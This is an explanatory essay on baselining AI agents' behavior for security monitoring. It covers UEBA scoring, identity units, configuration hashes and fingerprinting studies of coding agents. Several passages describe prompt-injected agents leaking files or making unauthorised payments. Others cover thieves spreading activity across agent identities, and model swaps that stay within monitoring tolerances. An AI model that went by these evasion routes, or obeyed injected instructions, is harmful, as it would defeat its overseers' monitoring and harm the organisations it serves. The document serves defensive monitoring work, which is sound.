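# Behavioral baselines for AI agents that have no stable identity across sessions

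## How behavioral baselining works and what it assumes about the actor

A behavioral baseline is a statistical description of normal activity that a monitoring system compares with new activity. Security teams use baselines to find intruders with stolen passwords and employees who abuse their access, because both have valid logins and permissions and only their behavior is wrong. Commercial software for this is called user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA). It keeps a baseline for each user, device or service in an organisation and scores departures from it.

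Organisations now also have to monitor AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing actions for tools to carry out. Exabeam, a UEBA vendor, already sells a product that treats agents as another kind of entity, but they fit awkwardly. An agent may start every run with no memory of the last, run as hundreds of copies at once, and behave differently from one day to the next when someone replaces its model. How much of a problem this is depends on how baselining works for people and what it assumes about them.

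### From log entries to an alert

UEBA software first collects events such as sign-ins, file openings, permission changes and program launches on a laptop. It then ties each event to an entity. This step goes wrong often enough that Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* lists it among the method's main difficulties. If a log entry has a username without its domain, the software cannot merge the entry with the rest of the account's activity and treats one person as two entities.

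The software builds a profile of each entity by summarising its events over a fixed period. The length of that period depends on the behaviour being checked. Microsoft Sentinel, a cloud service for security logs, uses 180 days of history to check whether a user has performed a given action before, 90 days for the countries a user connects from, 30 days for browsers and 7 days for sudden bursts of similar operations.

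The software then compares new activity with the profile, and usually also with the behaviour of the user's peers and of the whole organisation. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes all three comparisons. A peer group is a set of actors expected to behave alike. Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers for each user based on shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors. It gives small groups more weight, since two people on a six-person payroll list probably have more in common than two people on the all-staff list. Comparing users with their peers filters out much behaviour that is new but harmless. For example, one of Microsoft's sample queries looks for failed sign-ins from a country that is both new for the user and uncommon among the user's peers. It would not flag a failed sign-in by an employee who has followed colleagues to a new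 overseas office, because the country is new only for the employee.

The comparison yields a score, from 0 to 10 in Sentinel. Gartner, a market-research firm, described 0 to 100 as the usual scale in the products it reviewed. Sadowski, Litan and colleagues (2018), in *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, present the score as the main difference from older tools, where a rule either fired or did not. With scores, analysts can begin with the users and machines that look riskiest. High scores become alerts, which a person must investigate because the software measures only how unusual something is. A clerk who downloads the whole customer list may be stealing it or may have a new assignment.

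Finally, the profile updates. Sentinel recompiles its baseline each time it uses it, so old behavior drops out of the window as new behavior enters. Such a baseline adapts to a promotion or a change of project, but it adapts just as readily to a thief who changes behavior gradually. Sadowski and colleagues also caution that if a user or a whole peer group was already misbehaving when profiling began, that misbehavior becomes part of the baseline and will not look anomalous.

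### Two simple scores

Commercial products combine many signals, but most of the logic is visible in two of them.

The novelty score shows whether an entity and an attribute, such as a country, application, device or file store, have occurred together before. For example, the score is 1 if the pair (this user, this file store) does not occur in the look-back window, and 0 otherwise. Graded versions measure how rare the pair is. Replacing the user with the peer group or the organisation gives the wider comparisons described above.

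The z-score handles quantities. Let x be today's value, μ the average over the window and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily values typically lie from the average. Then

z = (x − μ) / σ

An employee opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Today the employee opens 95, for a score of (95 − 40) / 10 = 5.5 standard deviations above the average.

How surprising that is depends on the shape of the data. If daily file counts followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, a day this high would come about once in 50 million. Without any assumption about the shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that values at least z standard deviations from the average make up no more than 1/z² of the total, here about one day in 30. Real file counts have quiet weeks and frantic quarter-ends, so the truth lies somewhere in that enormous range. (How many false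 alarms a threshold produces depends further on how many actors one watches and how rare real attacks are.)

Practitioners may apply a baseline only to machines with enough history and steady enough behavior. *Adoption Guide* (Ninichuck, 2025) describes a published rule from Google's security platform that does this. The rule raises an alert when a machine receives far more data in a day than it usually does, but it only tests machines that have data for at least 9 of the last 30 days and a standard deviation less than a tenth of their average. In the example, a server with nine days of history averages 100 MB a day with a standard deviation of 5.77 MB. The ratio of the two is 0.058, so the server qualifies. The rule sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average, at 111.54 MB, so a day of 115 MB triggers an alert. A laptop that receives 50 MB one day and 5 GB the next varies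 too much to be tested.

The employee in the example above would also fail that stability filter, with a ratio of 10/40, or 0.25. A rule this strict would therefore never score that employee's behaviour, even though z = 5.5 looked like an obvious alert. Sadowski and colleagues make the same point about system administrators and software developers, who can work so irregularly that profiling them becomes much more problematic and organisations have to rely partly on hand-written rules.

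Both scores also miss anyone whose behavior fits the profile. Ninichuck describes an insider who borrows a colleague's login, works during that colleague's normal hours, and sends out a stolen archive in hundreds of small pieces over 30 days, so that no single day stands out. The proposed remedy is to link weak signals using rules for known attack steps, such as compressing files on a sensitive server and then altering the logs.

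### Where the idea came from

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) set out the general scheme, and most of today's pipeline is recognisable in it. It starts from the hypothesis that someone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally, so a record of normal use should expose the intrusion. The model has subjects (usually users), objects such as files and programs, audit records of what each subject did to each object, and profiles that describe the usual pattern. It includes several statistical tests for comparing a new record with a profile. One test uses the mean and standard deviation, with Chebyshev's inequality as the guide to how unusual a value is. The paper also discusses what profile to give a new user.

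The commercial market came much later. According to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*, Gartner published its first guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014. A year later Gartner added "entity" to the name. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* explains that this extended the practice from people to servers, routers and other connected devices. By that October, the vendor Varonis (2015) was announcing its place in the new guide. The separate market was small, with about $50 million of spending in 2015. In 2018 Sadowski and colleagues expected it to disappear as a category by 2021 because larger security products were absorbing the technique. Sentinel and Google's platform are two such products that include it.

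The "entity" in UEBA includes things that are not people. For example, Microsoft looks for unusual sign-ins by service principals and managed identities, which are accounts that software uses. A server that runs the same backup every night is in some ways better suited to baselining than a person. An AI agent's behavior is less regular than that server's, and its identity is less continuous than a person's.

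### What the method assumes

None of these products comes with a list of its assumptions about the actor, but one can read them off the design.

The most basic assumption is that a single, persistent actor uses each account. The software profiles the account, but analysts use that profile to draw conclusions about a person. Unusual behavior suggests that someone else may be using the account only if the same person normally uses it.

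Baselining also assumes that the person's habits change slowly. A 180-day window is useful because someone's behavior in March is a good guide to their behavior in August. If habits changed every week, most of the data in the window would be out of date.

Some of the best-known detections assume that the actor is in one place at a time. Microsoft flags "impossible travel" when one account is active in two distant locations within less time than the journey would take, which it says may mean that two people share the credential. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* flags two sign-ins within 90 minutes, at least 500 km apart, at an implied speed of 800 km/h or more. Elastic excludes non-interactive sign-ins from the rule because automatic login renewals routinely pass through cloud data centres unrelated to the user's location, so the assumption already fails for ordinary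 background software.

Behavioral baselining requires enough history. Microsoft's detector for atypical travel takes 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, to learn a new user's pattern. Its detector for unfamiliar sign-ins stays off for at least five days for a new account and may return to learning mode after a long absence. Sadowski and colleagues told buyers to allow at least 30 days for a trial, partly so that the software could build its baselines.

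Peer comparison depends on the least visible assumption, that different actors make their mistakes largely independently. When one clerk in a department of twenty opens the wrong folder, comparison with the other nineteen shows that this is unusual. If all twenty opened it on the same morning for the same reason, it would look normal.

### What is different about an agent

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an agent's core loop, in which a program prompts the model for the next step, runs the tool it picks, feeds the result back, and repeats. This program, which also supplies the model with its tools and context, is the harness. An agent's configuration is the exact combination of model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, harness and settings. A session is one run, from the opening of the agent's context to its end. An instance is one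 running copy of the agent, and many instances can run at the same time.

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* uses "agent" for the stored definition (model, system prompt, tools and add-ons) and "session" for a running instance of it with a specific task. In Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview*, developers likewise create agents from configurations, which a harness then runs. On both services, the specification persists and individual runs of it take the actions. A session's trace is the recorded sequence of its actions and tool results, and any baseline is built from traces.

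A change of model can abruptly alter habits that baselining assumes will change slowly. Anthropic reports that agents running on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish and cut work short as they neared their context limit, but that agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 did not. A baseline of how sessions end, built on the older model, would have been wrong from the newer model's first session. Between such changes, an agent's behavior may be steadier than an employee's, so its history shows sudden shifts more than gradual drift.

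An edited prompt has the same effect on a smaller scale. If an operator adds one line telling a support agent to check the billing database before answering, every session the next morning accesses a database that no session accessed before the edit. Each session gets a novelty score of 1, even though the agent is doing what the operator asked.

Stateless sessions, which carry nothing over from earlier ones, fit poorly with the assumption that an actor persists over time. Tuesday's session resembles Monday's because they share a configuration. An agent can also run as several instances at once, which conflicts with the assumption that an actor is in one place at a time. Anthropic mentions that the software company Notion runs dozens of agent tasks in parallel. If 40 sessions used a credential yesterday and 120 use it today, the credential's activity triples even though each session behaves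 as before.

Copies of an agent also share their mistakes. If 100 clerks each independently have a 1% chance of doing something odd but harmless on any given day, about one of them stands out from the rest on a typical day. If 100 copies of an agent all do the odd thing whenever a shared tool returns a malformed reply, and that happens one day in a hundred, the average is still one odd case a day. But there are no odd cases on 99 of those days and 100 on the other, when no copy stands out because they all do the same thing.

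Agents produce plenty of data. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) puts their event rates at ten to a thousand times those of human users. But too little of that data comes from the agent's current configuration. If the prompt changed a few days ago, most of a month's logs are of limited use for a baseline.

Agents vary in how much they remember between sessions. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a session on its service starts with a fresh context by default, but developers can attach a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent can read and write and that persists across sessions. An agent with its own store is closer to the lasting actor that UEBA assumes, since it can pick up preferences and learn from errors. It can also change without anyone editing its configuration. For example, Anthropic offers a scheduled process that reviews past sessions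 and rewrites the stored memories between runs. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can work on the same store at once. A bad note written in one session can therefore affect many others. The service logs which agent and session each memory came from, and a monitor will need that log to explain a sudden change in behavior.

### Stolen credentials, manipulated agents, changed tendencies

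An analyst who gets an alert about an employee can phone the person and ask, so one alert can serve several purposes. With agents, it helps to decide in advance what the monitor should catch. Sharif's proposal, for example, applies UEBA to agents nearly unchanged. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that the task force has not endorsed. Sharif issued a new version in August 2026. The threats it lists include a stolen signing key, an agent influenced by malicious input, and an agent whose behavior drifts after someone replaces its model or another component. The draft relies on departures from a baseline to detect all three, but confirming or ruling out each one requires different evidence.

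When a thief uses an agent's credential, the agent itself may be working correctly. The useful evidence is where the requests come from: an unfamiliar network address, different client software, or actions in a database's log that match no session in the harness's records. Behavior helps only if the thief does something the agent would not, because requests of the same kinds and in the same volumes fit the baseline. Systems that give agents verifiable identities do not help once the thief has the key.

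A manipulated agent has the right credential, the right host and the right configuration. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The evidence of manipulation is within a single session, in what the task was, what the agent read and what it did next. Sending a file to an outside address might be routine for the configuration but plainly wrong in a session whose task was to summarise an invoice. A baseline that records only how often the agent sends files will miss the manipulation.

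Changed tendencies are the reverse case, because every session may look acceptable by itself while the whole population has shifted. Agents might give up a little earlier, for example, or ask for permission a little less often. Detecting the shift requires many sessions from before and after it, on comparable tasks. Comparing current sessions with each other is useless, because they have all shifted together. Sharif proposes that operators sign a record of every deployment change, so that an abrupt shift without a preceding record raises an alarm. That would help distinguish an authorised update from tampering within the operator's own systems. It helps less when the provider changes the model without changing its name, because the operator then has no change to record.

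## Choosing what to attach the baseline to

An employee's account and credential are usually used only by that employee, so it hardly matters which of the three a profile describes. But a hundred agent instances may share one credential, one registered name may outlast several models, and one configuration may serve everyone in a company. An operator can keep a baseline for any of these, and the choice affects whether the baseline will reveal a stolen credential, a manipulated session or a change in the agent's tendencies.

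Security researchers met a similar problem in the 1990s, with actors that could be even more short-lived than an agent's session.

### Profiling the program instead of the process

A process is one run of a program. On a Unix mail server, processes of the mail program sendmail start, handle their messages and end, often several at a time. None lasts long enough to have its own baseline. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) kept one profile for the program and compared each process with it. They chose programs that run with full administrator rights because these can do the most damage and their behavior is limited and fairly stable.

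The profile records the order of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. To build it, software slides a short window along a normal trace and notes which calls appear one, two and three places after each call. The paper's example is the sequence open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The first call after "open" is "read" or "getrlimit", the second is always "mmap", and the third is "mmap" or "close".

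Suppose a new process makes the same calls except that the fourth is "open" instead of "mmap". This creates four pairs that never occurred in the normal trace, including one "open" directly after another. A trace of L calls with a look-ahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, here 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. Four of the 18 are mismatches, so the process scores 22%.

For sendmail, the researchers wrote 112 test messages that exercised as many normal variations as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but a profile of only about 1,500 entries, and after the first 3,000 or so calls almost nothing new appeared. With the same window size, other programs mismatched sendmail's profile at rates of roughly 5% to 32%. Attacks on sendmail were harder to see, at 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, scored 1.8%, more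 than some of the attacks did. (A follow-up by Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, also learned profiles from live use.)

Each profile was specific to a software version, its configuration, the type of machine and local usage. This is close to what an agent needs, because a new session has no history of its own, but many earlier sessions may have run with the same configuration.

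The analogy fails in several places, though. Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences to repeat because a program's code is mostly static and makes its calls at fixed points. A language model picks each action based on everything in its context, so one configuration produces different sequences for different tasks, and sometimes for the same task. Measurements are needed to determine whether the sequences are still regular enough to profile.

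The attacks also differ. The 1996 method works when an attack makes sendmail do something its code does not normally do, but prompt injection need not make an agent do anything unusual. An agent that reads and sends email all day can leak a document with one ordinary read and one ordinary send, and the only sign may be the recipient's address. Forrest and colleagues ignored such parameters. Ignoring them loses even more information with agents, because a single tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything under one name.

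Finally, the researchers did not account for changes in normal behavior, and they expected to miss an intruder who used someone else's account. They suggested user profiles for catching such intruders, so a baseline attached to only one kind of unit was not enough even for sendmail.

### Six candidates

An agent that handles supplier invoices signs in with a key, and the company's directory lists it as "invoices-01". Its configuration is a particular model, prompt and set of tools. Its role is invoice clerk. Its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, is whichever employee forwarded the invoice. Its task this time is to extract a total. When it opens a file, that event belongs to six histories, those of the key, the directory entry, the configuration, the role, the principal and the task.

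| Unit | What stays constant | What breaks it | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Permissions, and usually the network and client software behind the requests | Key rotation; agents or instances that share a key | Finding stolen credentials |
| Registered agent identity | Name, owner and permissions, even when the key changes | A new model or prompt under the old name; temporary identities | Finding stolen credentials; finding manipulation that leads to an unfamiliar resource |
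| Configuration | Model, prompt, tools, harness and settings | Any edit; a silent update, in which the provider changes the model but not its name | Finding changed tendencies; finding manipulation, if combined with task type |
| Role | The job and the resources it normally requires | New duties; a different mix of work | Comparing tendencies before and after a change of configuration |
| Principal | The person's permissions and usual business | Several agents working for one person; a person and an agent sharing an account | Finding misuse of a person's access, including through a stolen credential |
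| Type of task | The steps and data the task normally needs | Wrong labels; new kinds of task | Finding manipulated sessions |

Configuration is the natural first choice for studying tendencies, since it includes most of what shapes an agent's behavior. But a baseline for one configuration stops applying when the configuration changes. To find out whether a new model gives up sooner than the old one, the operator needs to attach the baseline to something both models share, such as their role, and compare them on similar tasks.

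Task type matters most for detecting manipulation, because an action that is routine for "invoices-01" across all its sessions may almost never happen in sessions that only extract totals. The task label should come from whatever started the session, before the agent has read any outside text, because an attacker's instructions may influence a label the agent chooses later.

Combining units quickly reduces the data available for each baseline. Four configurations and 15 types of task make 60 combinations, so 3,000 sessions a month leave an average of 50 for each, and far fewer for the rarer tasks. Logging all six units with every event is safer than fixing the groups in advance, because an analyst can merge groups later but cannot split them by a field that nobody recorded.

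### Registered agent identities at Microsoft

Commercial products mostly start from the registered identity. Microsoft Entra, which signs people and software in to an organisation's systems, has a generally available feature called Agent ID that gives agents their own entries in the directory. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for overseeing agents.

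Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a template that also holds the credentials. When an agent needs to act, its software uses the blueprint's credentials to request an access token, a temporary pass, for that agent's identity. Administrators can set a policy on the blueprint that covers every identity made from it, or disable the blueprint to lock them all out. It makes sense to keep a baseline for the blueprint as well as for each identity, because someone who steals a blueprint's credential may be able to act as any of its identities, and could spread the activity across so many of them that no single identity looks unusual.

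A blueprint is different from a configuration. The shared properties Microsoft lists for a blueprint are a description, the roles people can have when using the agent, the publisher and some authentication settings. They don't include the model or the prompt, so a developer can replace both while the directory entry stays the same.

How much activity one identity covers depends on the operator. In a retail example in Microsoft's design guide, three agents share a blueprint but have a separate identity for each role: store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. Other designs use one identity per department, or a temporary identity that a coordinating agent creates for one interaction and then deletes. Parallel copies of an agent can share one identity. Microsoft advises against creating a separate identity for each copy, meeting or document, and leaves the application to tell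 sessions apart with its own identifiers. A temporary identity has no history to compare with, so any baseline for it has to come from the blueprint or the role.

Microsoft keeps baselines of normal activity for these identities and monitors each agent for anomalies, according to its May 2026 documentation. Two of the six detections it lists clearly depend on the agent's own past: access to resources it does not usually use, and more sign-ins than usual. A third flags failed attempts to access resources the agent has no permission for. The other three cover sign-ins on behalf of a user already considered risky, activity that matches known attack patterns, and an administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised.

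All six detections ran offline in May, meaning that Microsoft calculated them after the sign-in. Offline results can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, according to Microsoft's general guide to its risk detections, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. This may be changing. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a public log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, records that the page on access policies for agents now lists real-time risk information among its signals. But the log, last copied in early November, has no entry showing that any of the six detections has moved to real time.

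The documentation doesn't specify a learning period for the baseline or explain what happens to it when the model or prompt changes. Both baseline detections concern sign-ins and resources, so they are better suited to detecting stolen credentials than prompt injection. They would catch prompt injection only if it made the agent access resources it hadn't used before or sign in more often. Ordinary growth could also trigger the sign-in detection. Agents acquire tokens on every interaction, according to Microsoft, so adding parallel copies would probably increase sign-ins under their shared identity.

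### When the agent borrows a user's permissions

Many agents act under the permissions of a signed-in user. Graeber, writing for the security company Red Canary, gives the example of someone who asks an agent in an Entra chat to do administrative work. The user is then the subject of the token, the party whose access it represents. According to a clarification in the documentation change log, policies aimed at agent identities do not apply to such traffic. An administrator who has blocked risky agents may therefore still be allowing them to act through a user's permissions, unless a policy for users covers this case.

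Delegation also distorts baselines. Suppose the employee from the earlier example, who opens 40 files a day, now has an agent that opens 400 more on their behalf. The user's profile shows a spike at first, but if the work continues, the rolling window absorbs it, and a thief who copies 400 files then looks normal. A profile for the agent averages over everyone it works for, so it could miss that the agent has begun reading payroll data for one of them. A baseline for each user-agent pair avoids both problems, though many pairs will have little history.

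To build a baseline for an agent-user pair, the operator must identify both the agent and the user from the logs. Entra's sign-in logs can help because they include agent sign-ins whose subject is a real user. Other logs are less clear. Some agents have a second account, a user account that Microsoft provides for systems that accept only user accounts. The activity logs of Microsoft Graph, the interface to much of Microsoft 365, record an agent identity as an application and its second account as a user. Analysts have to match these entries against the sign-in logs to find out which "users" are agents. Entra cannot calculate sign-in risk for calls that bypass it.

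### Signed events in the AEBA draft

AEBA, Sharif's unendorsed draft for applying UEBA to agents, also attaches the baseline to a registered agent. The agent's identifier must match its signing key or have a key registered to it. Each event is signed and carries a sequence number and a hash of the previous event, which is a short string computed from that event's data that changes if any of the data changes. If someone deletes or alters an event, the hash in the next event no longer matches.

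The draft requires two baselines for each agent, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days. They include the rate of events, the variety of tools and the cost per task, among other measures, and every new event gets a deviation score from 0 to 1. An agent may also belong to a peer group for comparison, but only if a recognised authority has signed the membership list, so that an agent cannot put itself in a group with looser norms.

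Sharif's draft reports no tests, but it illustrates the scheme with a hypothetical example. A shop's payment agent makes 95% of its payments through one service, typically for around $40. After a prompt injection, it attempts repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient through another service, at almost four times its usual event rate. This changes nearly every measure at once, whereas a single $45 payment to the wrong recipient would be much harder to spot.

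The draft's signed records of deployment changes cover new model versions, but the draft has no rule for what to do with the baseline after a declared change. At a steady volume of work, two-thirds of the 90-day baseline still describes the old model 30 days after the switch, while the 24-hour baseline describes only the new one. The draft treats a large gap between the two baselines as a sign that an attacker is gradually shifting the agent's normal behavior, but an authorised model change could produce the same gap for weeks.

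The draft also lets operators pass baselines between hosts, so an agent's history moves with it. This helps if the new host runs the same configuration. If the new host uses a different model or different tools, the imported history describes the behavior of a different system, even though the agent's name is the same.

### Why behavior needs an independently known identity

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) argue against relying on behavior, instead of records, to infer what is running. They wanted to find unapproved agents on company laptops, and they divide what a detector can observe about a program p into its behavior and its identity. The behavior β(p) includes the processes it starts and the timing and volume of its connections. The identity ι(p) consists of names, such as those of the product, its publisher or the remote service it contacts.

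Two programs a and b are behavioral twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Any detector f that uses only β must give f(a) = f(b), so if a is an agent and b is ordinary software, it flags both or neither. In one of the paper's pairs, both programs run the same Python script, which keeps a command shell open. The program that contacts Anthropic's model service is an agent, while the one that contacts a public index of Python packages is not.

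Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of them twins. They used two rules that match programs with an encrypted outside connection and a command shell running beneath them. Both rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in at least three of five runs. It missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, because it could not identify the service at the other end.

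The paper acknowledges limits to this result. All the tests ran on one Windows workstation, the scans took place within seconds of each agent's start, and some of the cases had already been used to correct the detector. The two rules were also crude. A richer detector might use, for instance, the delay between a model's reply and the next command, and the argument does not rule out that this would separate real agents from real automation.

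Their experiment also tested telling agents from ordinary software, rather than telling one agent configuration from another. The logic still applies to a thief whose requests fit the agent's baseline and to two models that differ only in ways nobody measures. Adding features makes exact matches rarer, but the operator still needs some evidence of identity that does not come from behavior.

That evidence needs upkeep too. An early version of the detector reported leftovers of a GitHub command-line agent that was not installed on the machine. It did so because another GitHub product had begun to share the agent's settings folder.

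### Provenance paired with a behavioral fingerprint

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping both kinds of evidence and checking them against each other. Under this scheme, an agent has a provenance record and a behavioral fingerprint. The provenance record contains a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), a version label and a snapshot of the configuration. The fingerprint is built from measures such as response time and refusal rate over a period of, say, 30 days, and is meant to show whether the agent still runs as declared. The scheme also includes a cryptographic key and a record of which person delegated what authority to the agent.

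The scheme keeps the weights private after deployment, so outsiders can read the registered weights hash but cannot recompute it from the running model. Instead, they have to look for inconsistencies between the record and the model's behavior. For example, if the record specifies replies within 200 milliseconds and replies take 220, the check fails. Ramil and colleagues note that the cause could be a malicious modification, drift or simply a busy server.

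They prove that the check detects a swapped model if the swap moves at least one monitored measure a from its baseline by more than a set tolerance:

|measured(a) − baseline(a)| > τ

The proof is sound but shows little, because its condition is nearly the same as its conclusion. A model swap that keeps every measure within tolerance goes undetected, as the authors acknowledge. It is still unknown how often real swaps change the monitored measures, and only experiments can answer that. The useful part of the proposal is pairing the baseline with a provenance record, so that an unexplained shift in behavior raises the specific question of whether the declared model is still the one running.

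### Recording the configuration with every event

An operator can have the most useful part of such a record without any of the surrounding cryptography. At the start of each session, and again if anything changes during it, the harness writes down the configuration. For the invoice agent it might look like this:

```
{
  "harness": "invoice-runner 3.8.1",
  "model_requested": "example-model-large",
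  "model_version_reported": null,
  "settings": "sha256:d07a...",
  "system_prompt": "sha256:41c0...",
  "tools": "sha256:9be2...",
  "weights": null
}
```

The record stores the prompt, tools and settings as hashes, which keeps it short and keeps their contents out of the logs. The harness then puts the whole record into a standard form, with a fixed field order and uniform spacing, and hashes it. This produces a configuration hash, which goes into every event next to the session identifier, credential, agent identity, role, principal and task type. Sharif's draft uses the same methods, standardised JSON and the SHA-256 hash function, to chain its events.

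Comparing hashes shows whether two configurations are identical, but not how similar they are. Correcting a typo in the prompt changes the hash as completely as switching models does. The full record is therefore worth storing once for each new hash, so an analyst can see which part changed and decide whether to pool the sessions.

The harness should hash the prompt template and log inserted values, such as the date or the user's name, separately. Otherwise, every day or every user gets a new configuration. For the same reason, it should keep any memory store that the agent rewrites between sessions out of the hash and log it separately. It should hash tool definitions as the model received them, because a tool on someone else's server can change without a release on the operator's side. The code behind a tool can also change while its definition stays the same, so the record should include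 the tool's own version number if it has one.

The entries marked "null" are those the operator cannot see. A customer who uses a model through a provider's service knows the model name the harness requested and records it, along with any more exact version the provider returns. The customer normally cannot inspect the weights, the serving software or any instructions the provider adds. In the formal model of Ramil and colleagues, a withheld attribute has no value, and the log should treat it the same way. Copying the public model name into the version field, or carrying forward the last known version, makes a guess look like evidence that nothing changed.

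An operator who runs downloaded weights on its own machines can fill in these fields. For everyone else, matching hashes mean only that the recorded parts of the configuration are the same. Sessions from before and after a silent update can have the same hash, in which case an operator can detect the difference only from their traces.

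## Checking whether an agent configuration behaves consistently enough

A configuration hash shows which sessions to group, but a baseline for the group is useful only if those sessions behave alike. Consistent behavior is less certain for an agent than for a person or a program like sendmail, because an agent's actions vary with the task and sometimes between runs of the same task.

Fingerprinting experiments provide the most direct evidence of consistent behavior. A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern in traces that distinguishes one agent configuration from others. If a classifier can identify which agent produced a trace that was not in its training data, separate sessions of that agent must share some measurable pattern.

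### Ten coding agents

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents using public traces from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real bugs in software projects. Seven of the agents ran different models in the same harness, SWE-agent, and the other three used different harnesses. Most had about 300 traces each. Oderinwale reduced each trace to general actions, such as searching the project, reading a file, making an edit or running a test, and merged frequently repeated sequences of actions into longer units.

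A classifier then attributed 85.7% of unseen traces to the right agent, against 11.1% by chance. (That is one in nine, although the paper lists ten agents. The gap is far too large for this to matter.)

The classifier might have learned to recognise particular bugs instead of agents. To test this, Oderinwale divided the tasks into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy changed by only 0.007, so an agent's habits carry over to bugs the classifier has not seen.

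Some of these habits are easy to spot. In Claude 4's traces, 60% of consecutive action pairs were one file read followed by another, five times the comparison rate. Other habits are distinctive but rare. The agent that ran DeepSeek-R1 in a harness called DARS created a file straight after a search about 32 times as often as the comparison rate, but this pair made up only 2% of its transitions. Its traces averaged 24 steps, so the pair would occur about once every two sessions, and a monitor would often not find it in a single session.

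Some agents were also much harder to identify than the 85.7% average suggests. Per-agent results use the F1 score, which combines the share of an agent's traces that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that agent that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Agents in tightly scripted harnesses scored close to 1, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both in SWE-agent, scored only 0.20 to 0.30. An operator could not rely on action patterns to show that one of those two models had replaced the other.

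All the models that produced these traces date from 2025 or earlier. Oderinwale's definition of a fingerprint also requires consistency over time, but the experiment does not follow any agent over weeks or months.

### Measuring how far apart two agents are

A classifier's accuracy shows that agents differ but not by how much. For this, Oderinwale uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, here the shares of each type of action in two agents' traces. It builds on entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is:

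H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over all action types v. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and 1 for an agent that splits its actions evenly between two types. The divergence between agents p and q is then

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

The result measures how much more varied an equal mix of the two agents' actions is than the individual agents' actions are on average. With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1, as *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) notes in defining a similar score. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the agents have no action in common.

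Suppose agent A's actions are 80% reads and 20% edits, and agent B's are 40% reads and 60% edits. Their equal mixture is 60% reads and 40% edits. The entropy is 0.722 for A and 0.971 for both B and the mixture, so the divergence is 0.971 − ½(0.722 + 0.971), or about 0.125. If A's actions were instead 90% reads and 10% edits, and B's were the reverse, the divergence would be about 0.53.

Oderinwale's coding agents are often about that far apart. The divergence averaged 0.518 between models of the same family from different generations. It was 0.533 for one model in two harnesses, and only 0.250 between a model and its distilled student, a smaller model trained on the larger one's traces. Changing the harness thus altered behavior about as much as changing model generation. The harness comparison rests on a single model, Claude 3.5, and one of the two harnesses was Agentless, which follows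 a largely fixed script. Two open-ended harnesses might differ less.

The paper also gives these values as multiples of a baseline (3.0 times for the student, 6.3 and 6.5 times for the others). The baseline is therefore about 0.08, but Oderinwale does not define it. If it is the divergence between two batches of traces from the same agent, it is the most useful number in the table, because it shows how much variation an operator should expect when nothing has changed.

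Published divergence values are comparable only if they use the same list of action types, because dividing actions into finer types can raise the divergence and never lowers it. Some papers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, so a divergence of 0.25 becomes a distance of 0.5. *COGENT* (2026), for example, uses the distance to compare agents' clicks and keystrokes with those of people.

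Simpler measures differ between models too. In SWE-agent, the average trace had 17.1 steps for Claude 3 Opus, about 33 for Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, and 64.8 for Claude 4. A z-score for session length based on the oldest model's average would have been badly wrong for the newest model.

### Newer models and web agents

More recent models also have recognisable habits. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three coding harnesses, with the aim of catching services that secretly substitute one model for another. Each agent received three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In one job, the first test run either worked normally or failed with a temporary error, and the researchers recorded whether the agent retried at once, looked for the cause or changed the code.

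Wang and colleagues treat the six sessions as one sample and describe it with 272 measurements, which exclude response times. With 15 reference samples per model, and separate references for each harness, the classifier identified the right model in 91.4% to 98.9% of cases. Accuracy was nearly as high with nine reference samples. The differences between models can be easy to see. On one small bug, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the edited file again before finishing, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests.

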